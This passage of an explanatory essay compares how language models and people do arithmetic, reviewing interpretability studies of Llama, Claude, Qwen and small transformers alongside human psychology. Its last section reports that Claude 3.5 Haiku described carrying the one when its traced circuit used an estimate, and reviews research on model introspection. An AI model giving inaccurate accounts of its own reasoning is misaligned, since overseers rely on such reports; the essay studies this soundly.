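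They first located the calculation by searching the stream at the last token for small sets of directions that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before MLP layer 18, they could swap the starting month alone. For example, copying October from one question into "two months after April" made the model answer December. Just after that layer, this swap mostly failed, but they could now swap the whole answer. The change happened at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, which suggested a shared mechanism.

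Next, they copied activity along the answer directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, and Llama answered February. Across many such pairs, the patched model named the expected month about as often as the unpatched model answers month questions correctly. Copying from a month question into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14. This worked in more than 60 percent of cases, counting the occasional answer of 114, and never produced a month.

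In the second experiment, questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even though both sums correspond to September. If Llama had already moved round a circle of months, it would have lost the distinction between the two sums. Llama had also often reached the right sum when its final answer was wrong. For example, it failed when asked for the month twenty months after October, but patching revealed the correct intermediate sum, 30. Patches from questions it got wrong revealed the correct sum 63 percent of the time.

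Llama's errors fit the same account. On a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May. But Llama answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55 percent correctly when it was larger. The circle of months appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25, after Llama has added the numbers. A model can therefore represent something as a circle without using the circle to calculate.

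Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama converts 14 to February. For weekdays, their patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, and another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. They have no good explanation for either result. They tested only one model, and only on questions about moving forward in time.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Llama adds using circles for the numbers, not the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used those circles to change Llama's answers about months. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and moving the circles to the positions for 6 shifted the answer from July towards June. This worked on average but failed for some questions, and the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator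 Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study from Goodfire, the interpretability company where part of the team works, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

The strongest evidence about how the addition works comes from 28 neurons in MLP layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons there. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in that layer left it at 86 percent. For months up to a year ahead, accuracy fell from 81 to 37 percent without the 28 neurons and to 78 percent without the others. The 28 neurons seem to perform most of layer 18's part in the addition, but they don't do all of the model's addition, because the other 31 layers remained intact in both tests. The additional errors Llama made without the other neurons were mostly on sums with two large operands, so the 28 probably leave out some neurons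 with long periods.

The neurons fall into groups by period. Those in the group for 5, for example, respond in a pattern that repeats every five numbers and write to the circle with a period of 5. We can picture each neuron's output as an arrow on its circle. The arrow lies along a fixed line, and the neuron's activity determines its length and which way it points along that line. A group's answer is the sum of its arrows, so no single neuron has to represent it. For four hours after 18:00, the arrows in the group for 5 add up to one that points roughly to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The group for 10 also points to 2, and the group for 2 points to "even".

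The group for odd and even has two neurons. One responds when an even number and an odd one make an odd total, and the other when two even numbers make an even total. When the researchers switched off just these two, Llama's probabilities spread from the right month to neighbouring months. People can also use odd and even to reject a wrong answer, but in Llama this information helps produce the answer.

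These neurons may also help with the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Neurons in Llama's MLP layers can do the multiplication that the Clock requires, because each one forms two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one sum mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. One neuron's first sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the number of hours leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. We would expect this arrangement if the model multiplies. But for ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix both operands in both weighted sums, so the study doesn't show that Llama carries out the trigonometric formula.

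### How people might count months

Goodfire suggests that a person might recite the months from August or picture them in a circle, and suspects that nobody does the calculation Llama's way. Researchers have studied how people imagine the year, but there seems to be no direct evidence on how they work out which month comes several months after another.

The available evidence makes Llama's method look less strange. *Where Are the Months?* reports a large online survey in which people found it natural to place the months on a clock face and mostly agreed on numbering them from 1 to 12. When asked how many "hours" lay between December and March, 64 percent said three. To find the month six months after August, someone who thinks of August as 8 could easily add 6 and subtract 12, or see that 2 is opposite 8 on the clock face.

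*An extended case study on the phenomenology of sequence-space synesthesia* describes a man who experiences the months as a circle with August at the top and February at the bottom. He could presumably see the answer at once, but the paper doesn't describe how he calculates. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes a calendar calculator who named the right weekday for 18 of 20 dates. He said that he turns the weekdays into musical notes, with C for Monday and B for Sunday. Based on this one person's report of his own method, he seems to translate the problem into another form before solving it, as Llama does, although his notes repeat every seven steps, just as the days do.

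Llama gets 14 as an intermediate result, as most people would, whereas the small transformer never produces the full sum as a separate step. At this level of detail, Llama resembles a person who numbers the months more closely than it resembles the small transformer. But it adds 8 and 6 differently from the way people do.

Llama and people may also have different reasons for reusing addition. Goodfire suggests that training encourages a model to use the same components for related tasks because it has a limited number of them. A person who has already learned to add doesn't need to learn a separate table for months. In both cases, one skill serves several purposes, which is evidence against the view that language models are collections of unrelated tricks. But Llama does not reuse the skill wherever it could. It did worse when asked explicitly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 than on questions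 about days, months and hours that require the same calculation.

### When the sum forms

Two studies from 2025 help show when Llama calculates an ordinary sum. Mamidanna and colleagues cut most of the connections between tokens in Llama 3 8B and found that the operands have to reach the last token in layers 15 and 16. The cut network still added three numbers correctly about 95 percent of the time without 59 of the 64 attention heads in those two layers. The most important of the remaining heads each attended to a different operand. This timing fits well with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the addition takes place at layer 18, just after the operands arrive.

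Other models and tasks fit the pattern less closely. GPT-J and Pythia needed seven or eight layers to move the operands, and their cut networks solved only about 62 to 65 percent of the additions that the full models got right. The cut version of Llama was almost perfect on direct questions, such as those beginning "What is the sum of", but failed on nearly every word problem and line of Python code. In those cases, other tokens apparently have to exchange information earlier, perhaps to establish which numbers the model should add.

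Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to follow the sum through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. By about layer 19, the probes could read both the total and the carries almost perfectly. They could read the separate digits of the total with high accuracy only around layer 28. The token for the right answer first became the top-ranked token between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. Yan compares this sequence to a person working through a sum in steps.

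The probes give only weak support for that comparison. In column addition, a person needs the carry before the total, but here both become readable at about the same depth. A carry is also easy to infer from the total, whatever method produced it. If two numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a total ending in 5, there must have been a carry. Even the late appearance of the digits is doubtful. Yan's probes for the total chose among ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. That digit must therefore have been readable in those sums by layer 19. The probes for separate digits covered a much wider range of totals and were trained on only 800 examples, which may be why they succeeded later.

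Yan acknowledges that probes cannot show which information the model uses. But together, the probes and patching experiments suggest that the operands arrive at the last token, the model combines them within a few layers, and it then uses many of the remaining layers to turn the total into a token. The order is similar in GPT-J. It would be much the same whether the model rotated the numbers or looked up parts of the answer, so the timing doesn't show which method the model uses.

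### Rotation and rules of thumb

Much of the difference between the Clock and the bag of heuristics comes from where the researchers started. The Anthropic team that traced 36+59 through Claude began with the steps of the calculation, while Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the model represents numbers. The Anthropic team describes the two approaches as complementary, and sees Claude's exact and rough routes as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method.

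A single neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose its input is a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at totals ending in 5. If the neuron activates only near the peak, it will seem to follow a rule for "ends in 5". A neuron driven by a wave with a period of 100 will respond to a broad band of totals and seem to follow a rule for a range. The team found that some of Claude's important features respond to pairs of operands much like the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with waves.

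Lists of rules therefore leave out how neurons work together. The neurons in one of Feucht and colleagues' groups respond to different remainders, and someone who examined them one at a time could label each with its own rule of thumb, but the answer depends on the direction in which their arrows jointly point. A list of rules also doesn't explain why periods of 2, 5 and 10 keep appearing, whereas an account based on circles and base ten does. As in the small transformer, the groups in layer 18 work in parallel but all do the same kind of thing, so a model with many partial mechanisms can still have a single procedure.

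The rotation account is also incomplete. Some of Claude's features respond to totals that begin with 9 or with 95, and a few waves describe these features poorly. The account also doesn't explain how a model turns a total into a token. In GPT-J, this step takes up most of the second half of the network and seems to be where the errors of 10 arise. Many of the neurons that researchers have labelled heuristics directly raise the scores of particular answers, so they may belong mainly to this final stage. If so, a model could combine the operands by a fairly uniform method and then use a looser collection of rules to produce the answer. No study has yet followed both stages in one model closely enough to confirm this.

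Memorisation and rotation are hardest to tell apart for the last digit. Claude has features for pairs such as 6 and 9, which look like entries in a memorised table. Llama has neurons whose combined output points to a position on a circle with a period of 10. But ten positions allow only 100 pairs of inputs, and a table of those pairs gives exactly the same results as a rotation. Telling the two apart requires evidence about how the model gets from the operands to the total. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step in GPT-J, and Feucht and colleagues have only partly explained it in Llama.

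## Long sums: carries, errors and written steps

Long sums reveal differences between methods of addition that short sums don't, because a carry can start at one end of a number and change the digit at the other. People who add in columns work from the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model usually writes the leftmost digit first, before the digits whose carries could change it.

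### Each digit on its own

Llama 3 avoids part of this difficulty because it writes a total of up to three digits as a single token. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Arithmetic* that it still seems to work out the digits separately. For each neuron in the relevant MLP layers, they measured how well its activity distinguished one pair of digits in a given column, such as 7+1 in the units of 347+231, from other pairs. They grouped the most sensitive neurons into separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, then copied one circuit's activity from one sum into another. When they copied the units circuit's activity from 261+512, which is 773, into 347+231, the model answered 573 instead of 578.

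In Llama 3 8B, a swap changed only the intended digit in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 69 percent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures ranged from 15 to 34 percent. The circuits are also very large. On average, about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, whereas Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons accounted for most of one layer's role in addition.

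To test whether the circuits handle carries, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit's activity from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, into 347+231. If that circuit passed on a carry, the answer should be 582. The swap mostly pushed the model towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. In column addition, one step gives both the 2 and the carry, so the model's procedure is different. This fits with Claude's method for 36+59, which gets the tens from an estimate. But the researchers chose the neurons using only sums without carries, so they may have missed neurons that specialise in carrying.

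Some of the rules of thumb, or "heuristics", found in earlier studies may be parts of a calculation for one digit. In a small sample, neurons that respond to totals from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit, and neurons that respond to even totals belonged to the units circuit.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, and *The Lookahead Limitation* tested how far ahead they calculate. While the models were writing the hundreds digit of a total, probes could read the tens digit fairly well but got the units digit right less than 24 percent of the time. A model that calculates only one column ahead should fail mainly when that column adds up to 9, because the digit it is writing then depends on whether a carry from further right turns the 9 into a 10. Both models made most of their errors in these cases.

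The paper predicts that a model that guesses the carry when a column adds up to 9 will get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time. This treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the prediction should be nearer 95 percent. The models scored between 94.6 and 98 percent, which is still close to the corrected prediction. With four numbers, carries can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column totals leave the carry uncertain, compared with 1 of 19 for two numbers.

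### An exact method from left to right

A transformer can look more than one column ahead. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and concluded that it "can't use the human process" because it has to produce the highest digit first. It handled each digit of the answer in a separate stream. For the thousands digit, one attention head added the two thousands digits without a carry, a second checked whether the hundreds made a carry or added up to exactly 9, and a third checked whether the tens made a carry. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP layer then looked up the answer for each of the 60 combinations of these results, though they did not test this step.

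This method fails when a carry has to pass through several columns. A similar model answered 555+446 with 901 instead of 1001. It carried the 1 from the units to the tens, which made 10, but didn't carry the next 1 to the hundreds.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) removed this fault by using two or three layers and training on many more sums with long chains of carries. Of 46 small models, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million sums. They could solve 555555555+444444448, where a carry from the units changes every digit of the answer. Their method starts by giving each column one of three labels:

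$$T = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the digits add up to 8 or less} \\ U & \text{if they add up to 9} \\ 1 & \text{if they add up to 10 or more} \end{cases}$$

A 1 means the column definitely produces a carry, a 0 means it doesn't, and a U means it depends on the next column to the right. For 555+448, the labels from left to right are U, U and 1. The first U takes its value from the second, which takes its value from the 1, so the total, 1003, begins with a 1. The units column has nothing to its right, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0, and every U can be resolved.

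Quirke and colleagues found the parts of this method in all the accurate models that can add, and tested four of the models by patching. Changing just the relevant carry changed only the digit that depended on it. In one model, they kept the 48 components they had identified, out of 152, and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. The model retained 94 percent of its accuracy, but none when they instead kept 48 randomly chosen components.

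A person could use this method without much trouble. Someone giving the answer to 555+448 from left to right might well look past the columns that sum to nine to find one that shows whether there is a carry. But the researchers trained these models almost entirely on arithmetic, with extra examples of hard carries, and they don't claim that large language models use the same method.

### The carry as an estimate

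In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carries in a general language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit at a time, and it got 28 percent of the totals in a test set completely right. The researchers examined its activity as it wrote each digit, stopping at the first mistake so that earlier errors could not cause later ones.

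They propose that Qwen doesn't work out the carry as a whole number. It estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down. For a digit at position $p$, counted from the left, the potential is

$$\Phi_p = \frac{r_{p+1}}{10} + \frac{r_{p+2}}{100} + \frac{r_{p+3}}{1000} + \dots$$

where each $r$ is the total of one column further to the right, without any carry. For 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4+0.11, or 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds themselves add up to 5, so the digit is 6, and the full total is 651.

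If Qwen's estimate were exact, it would always get the carry right. Wen and colleagues assume instead that random noise, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, shifts the estimate up or down. An error occurs when the noise pushes it past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the part of the potential after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

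where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its average. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers false ones.

This formula accounted for 80 percent of the variation in Qwen's error rates, with a noise level of about 0.05. Errors were common when the potential was near a whole number and rare in between. With four numbers the noise rose to 0.12, and with five to 0.25.

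Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the sum is 132+241+325. The tens add up to 9 and the units to 8, so the potential for the hundreds digit is 0.98. An upward shift of 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations, would cause a false carry and make the hundreds digit 7 instead of 6. This would happen about 34 percent of the time. For 120+210+320, the potential is 0.50, so an error would need a shift of ten standard deviations, which almost never happens.

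| Carry potential | Correct carry | Chance of a wrong carry with noise of 0.05 | Chance with noise of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | practically zero | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2% | 34% |
| 0.98 | 0 | 34% | 47% |
| 1.05 | 1 | 16% | 42% |

The noise also limits how many columns to the right Qwen can use. When Qwen adds three numbers, the third column to the right can contribute at most 0.027 to the potential, about half the size of the noise. Qwen therefore uses roughly two columns, compared with one for the older models in *The Lookahead Limitation*.

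Probes partly support this account. At the fifth digit, they correctly read the last digit of the column total 98.6 percent of the time and the carry 96.8 percent of the time. When Wen and colleagues calculated each digit from two probes, one for the column total and one for the carry, 86.7 percent of digits were right. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised this to 96 percent, while replacing the column total raised it only to 90.5 percent. Carries are therefore the main source of error, at least in what the probes can read.

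The causal evidence is weaker. The researchers shifted Qwen's last-layer activity from its average when writing 4 after a carry of 1 towards its average when writing 5 after a carry of 2. As the account predicts, cases near a threshold needed a smaller shift than others to switch between 4 and 5. But the two averages differ in the digit as well as the carry, so the shift may have just made 5 more likely. In that case, the digit would still switch more easily wherever Qwen's prediction was already uncertain.

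The same pattern of errors appeared in the larger Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-3-4B and one of the small addition models when partly trained. In a fully trained small model, the activity for different digits formed more isolated clusters. Models may therefore begin with a continuous estimate and develop an exact method only after enough training on long sums.

If Wen and colleagues are right, Qwen's method resembles the one Claude uses for 36+59. Both combine an exact result for one column with an estimate of size, but in Qwen the estimate determines the carry for each digit in turn.

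### How people get long sums wrong

People also make carrying errors, but for different reasons. In experiments that the psychologist Graham Hitch published in 1978, adults doing long sums in their heads made more errors the longer they had to hold a piece of information before using it. If someone adding in columns forgets a carry, the next digit is too low by one.

About 93 percent of Qwen's errors at the fifth digit were also off by one, but this similarity doesn't mean much, since any mistake about whether to carry has that effect. The sums on which the errors occur are more informative. No column in 132+241+325 reaches 10, so someone adding in columns has no carry to forget, but it should be one of the hardest sums of its length for Qwen. 120+210+329 and 125+215+329 should be about equally easy for Qwen, with potentials of 0.59 and 0.69, though only the second requires a carry from the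 units.

People who had to give the leftmost digit first might also have trouble with a column that adds up to 9, as the models do. No study seems to have sorted people's errors by carry potential under these conditions.

Memory load also affects people and models differently, because a transformer can return to any digit in the text. But Qwen's noise grows as it adds more numbers, which looks like the effect of a heavier load. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention becomes spread too thinly, but they did not test this.

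Children make a more systematic kind of error, in which they apply the same faulty procedure consistently. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who developed the BUGGY model of children's arithmetic, describes many examples. One pupil answered 328+917 with 1345 instead of 1245. The units make 15, so the pupil correctly wrote 5 and carried 1 to the tens, but then added the same 1 again in the hundreds. Another common fault is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which turns 52−27 into 35.

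The single-layer transformer that answered 555+446 with 901 had a fault of this kind. It could carry once but not twice in a row, and that is enough to predict which sums it will get wrong and what it will answer. Qwen's errors are more like slips, since the formula predicts only how likely they are. GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 fit neither pattern, because they were no more common when a sum required a carry.

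### Why long multiplication is harder

Long multiplication puts more weight on intermediate results. Number the digits of the operands from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. To find digit $k$ of the product, a person or a model can calculate

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of $\hat{c}_k$ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12×34, the first step is 2×4=8. The second is 1×4+2×3=10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1×3+1=4, so the product is 408. With two four-digit numbers, a digit in the middle of the product depends on up to four multiplications and on a carry that reflects all the earlier ones.

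Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers with the units first, so the models didn't have to work out carries in advance. A two-layer model and a 12-layer model still each got less than 1 percent of products completely right. Both learned the digits at the ends of the product but never those in the middle.

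Either of two changes to training solved the problem. In the first, the researchers started with every intermediate step written out and removed a few more in each round until only the question and the answer remained. This model got every product in the test right without writing out any steps. In the second, they showed the model no steps but also trained it to predict $\hat{c}_k$ internally at each digit, and it reached 99 percent accuracy. The models evidently had the capacity to multiply, but standard training didn't lead them to the intermediate results they needed.

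The model trained on disappearing steps multiplies somewhat like a person working on paper, who writes down partial products and then adds them column by column. In the first layer, attention heads bring together pairs of digits and store information about their products at various tokens. In the second layer, other heads collect the products needed for the digit the model is about to write. But the model represents digits with Fourier features, placing the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another.

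Ordinary training fails less often than the paper's title suggests. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with two billion adjustable settings that reached 95 percent accuracy. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* that a small transformer with several layers reached 99.9 percent accuracy on five-digit multiplication, writing the answer from right to left without intermediate steps. The two studies used different networks and training data, which may explain their different results.

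The layout of the problem may matter too. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that distant digits depend on each other only because models receive the problem as a single line of text. When the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. People who multiply on paper get the same help by working in rows and columns.

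### The order of learning

Schools usually teach children to add single digits, then longer numbers without carrying, and then with carrying. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether transformers learn in a similar order.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. The models learned the leftmost digit of the total first and the units digit last. Training them to write the answer from right to left, as people do on paper, didn't change this order and slowed learning. When the models multiplied a long number by a single digit, they learned the digits from both ends towards the middle.

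The researchers explain this by how easily each digit can be learned from the training examples. A large leading digit in any of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so a model can improve its guess at the total's leading digit before it can add. No single digit helps it guess the units digit of the total. Once the model can predict the leading digit, it has indirect information about the carry into that column, which helps it learn the next digit. To test this, the researchers replaced the leading digit of each total with a random one, and the models also failed to learn the other digits.

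Qiu and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on sums of two five-digit numbers and found that it learned the units digit much faster than the others. It mastered columns without an incoming carry before columns with one, and had the most trouble with carries that pass through several columns. The researchers see this as evidence that transformers and people may share cognitive processes.

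The number of operands might account for part of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues' task uses two numbers, so the units digits can form only 100 combinations, compared with 10,000 for four numbers, which makes the units much easier to learn. Quirke and Barez also used two numbers in their original one-layer study, and found that the model quickly learned both the units, which need no carry, and the leading digit, which can only be 0 or 1.

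Neither study measured how children learn. Zhao and colleagues took the human order from the standard written procedure, and Qiu and colleagues compared their results with general findings about learners. Learning simple parts before the combinations that depend on them is also common, so it is weak evidence that transformers learn arithmetic the way people do. In *Assign and Add* (2026), Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a small transformer on modular addition in which letters sometimes stood for numbers. It learned to add plain numbers first and to look up the letters later, then used the same MLP layer for both. Children also learn to add before they learn algebra, but largely because teachers choose that order, whereas the transformer saw every kind of problem from the start.

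### Mental and written arithmetic

A model that writes out its working can use the method schools teach, because it can record a carry and return to it later, as a person does on paper. Qiu and colleagues found that a single-layer transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from zero to 80 percent when it wrote each problem as a series of simpler ones. When the model also wrote its answers from right to left, accuracy reached 99.6 percent. For long division, which people do from left to right, reversing the answer reduced accuracy.

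These results show that the taught procedures suit transformers, but not that transformers resemble people. Any system that can do only a limited amount in one step should benefit from smaller steps, and the best direction to work in depends on where carries and remainders come from. Models also don't always follow the steps they write. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often had invalid written steps, especially when the problems were hard.

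The nearest human counterpart to a forward pass is mental arithmetic, while a model's written steps are fairly compared with a person's working on paper. The conditions for mental arithmetic still differ somewhat, because a model writing a ten-digit total without showing its working has access to the question and every digit it has already written. The closest human equivalent is someone who reads a sum from a page and writes the answer from left to right without making notes.

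Models do arithmetic much more like people when both write out their steps. Both can add the units, write down a digit, carry the one and move left, so at that level of detail they follow the same algorithm. They still differ in how they carry out each step. To add 7 and 8, a person usually remembers 15, while the model needs at least one more forward pass, using whatever mixture of tables, estimates and rotations it uses for short sums.

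## What models and people say about how they added

A model that writes out its working leaves a record of its steps, though the record may be inaccurate. There is no such record when it answers in a single forward pass, so Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to explain its answer afterwards. They told it to answer 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to make 9.

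The circuit the researchers had traced combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit and contains no carry. When they traced the 95 in the conversation, they found the same features as for the bare sum, which suggests that Claude had not switched to the school method because it was asked in conversation. Claude's account is right that the 6 and the 9 mattered, but wrong about where the tens came from.

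Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, which often describes the school method. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to produce correct totals, which didn't require its explanations to match its calculations.

The architecture doesn't rule out an accurate report, because Claude wrote its explanation in later forward passes, and attention heads can copy information from the tokens where it had worked out the answer. But that information need not include anything about the method, or affect what Claude writes. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly describes models that give perfect textbook explanations of multiplication, but don't use them to guide their own calculations.

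New Savanna's *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) describes a video in which the physicist took the exchange as a sign that Claude lacks self-awareness. The exchange also suggests an argument about people and models:

1. People know how they add.
2. Models do not know how they add.
3. People and models therefore differ in kind.

A difference in self-knowledge doesn't show that models and people add differently, since two pupils can add in the same way even if only one of them can explain it. It could still be an important difference between people and models if people really do know how they add.

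### How well people know their own methods

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that we generally assume people can introspect. If someone says they are thinking about dogs, we believe them. But people can know what they are thinking without knowing how they came to think it.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In an example they borrowed from the psychologist George Miller, people asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it came to them.

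People are more forthcoming about their opinions and choices, but not necessarily more accurate. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these participants gave their new opinion. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

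Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Such explanations can be correct, but only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Lindsey and colleagues explain Claude's mistake in much the same way, saying that Claude described how people usually add instead of what it had done.

None of this evidence concerns arithmetic. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article's legacy "mixed" because it was cited often but led to no continuing research programme. Their own work on choice blindness shows that people can fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for another, and may then give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

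In *Telling stories*, Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that instructions changed the arithmetic strategies adults reported. The adults may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or the instructions may have changed how they calculated. *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols* shows that the way researchers collect reports can also matter. Ninety-nine fourteen-year-olds answered six questions twice, a week apart. Fifty-eight wrote down their answers and explanations, while 41 described their thinking aloud during and after each problem. The two groups differed in the strategies they used in the first session.

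In 2012, Michel Fayol and Catherine Thevenot found that adults added and subtracted faster when they saw the operation sign 150 ms before the numbers, but did not multiply faster. The researchers concluded that the plus sign prepares people to carry out a procedure, whereas people recall products from memory. The effect appeared even for small sums that people solve very quickly, such as 4+3, but not for doubles.

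Yet adults usually say they remember the answers to such sums. If they are counting without being aware of it, as Thevenot and Barrouillet propose, they could easily mistake the result for a memory. The experiments on practice suggest most of these reports are correct, but asking people can't settle the question.

### When people's reports are reliable

In their classic defence of verbal reports, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report information they attend to while they work, particularly if researchers ask during the task or immediately afterwards. They also argued that people can't report a process that never reaches their attention, and that asking people to explain such a process encourages them to make up a theory.

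Someone who adds 27 and 48 by subtracting 2 from 77 should therefore be able to mention the 77, but not how they recalled that 27+50 is 77.

Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson on one side and Ericsson and Simon on the other as typical of the polarised debate about introspection. For arithmetic, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Both allow that people can be unaware of how they retrieve something from memory, and Ericsson and Simon's defence mainly covers steps slow enough for people to notice.

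Robert Siegler's 1987 study of children's addition provides some of the best evidence that people can accurately report how they added. When children said they had counted on from the larger number, the size of the smaller number explained 86 percent of the variation in their response times. When they reported other methods, it explained less than 40 percent. If the children had been making up their reports, these percentages would not have differed so much.

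*Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* found similar support among 106 Dutch children, who solved simple multiplications and then described how they had done it. After the researchers allowed for differences in ability and in the problems, the reports largely matched known patterns of response times, accuracy and errors. Children can be slow on problems that adults solve quickly, so the reliability of a report depends on how a person solves a problem as well as on the numbers in it.

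### What newer models can report

A model can describe its own method correctly without introspecting, because it may have learned the description from text. Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of Claude's addition, sets a stricter standard for introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The model's report must be accurate and must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That influence must stay inside the network, so a report doesn't count if the model inferred its state from what it had already written. The report must also draw on a representation of that state.

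Claude's account of carrying the one is inaccurate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, likewise reject a model's description of how it produced a piece of creative writing. They accept one minimal example of introspection, in which a model correctly inferred its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. But Barez and colleagues cite a later finding that models judge their own temperature no better than they judge other models' temperatures, which suggests that they infer it from the text and have no special access to themselves.

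Lindsey tested introspection by adding the activity associated with a concept, such as "bread", to a model's normal activity and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 appeared to notice about one time in five.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, looked for a similar ability in eight smaller open models. He altered one part of a model's computation in some runs and nothing in others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The score was

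$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{unaltered}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{unaltered}})$$

where $g$ measures how strongly the model indicated a change. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and so does one that always answers yes. The pooled score was 0.5007.

Probes, however, detected the change in 75 to 95.8 percent of cases in two of the models, and a model that Ferrara trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's stated confidence gave a score of 0.647. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report.

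Models have done better in other experiments. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activity of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. The model was right 89.6 percent of the time when the disturbance was in the first layer, but only 37.7 percent when it was in the seventh. The disturbances were four times as large as the model's typical activity, which may have made them unusually easy to detect. Probes could sometimes locate them even in a network with random, untrained weights. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that success on this task need not mean that a model has broader access to its own computation.

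There is some evidence that models have internal machinery for such reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that affect whether a model reports a disturbance and where it says the disturbance is. Training can also help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a little extra training enabled models to describe their own features, and to do so better than other models trained to describe those features. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense, because a model already works with its own internal representations while another model has to learn to translate them. Even so, a model's failure to describe its method may reflect its training more than any fixed limit.

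### Silent sums in newer Claude models

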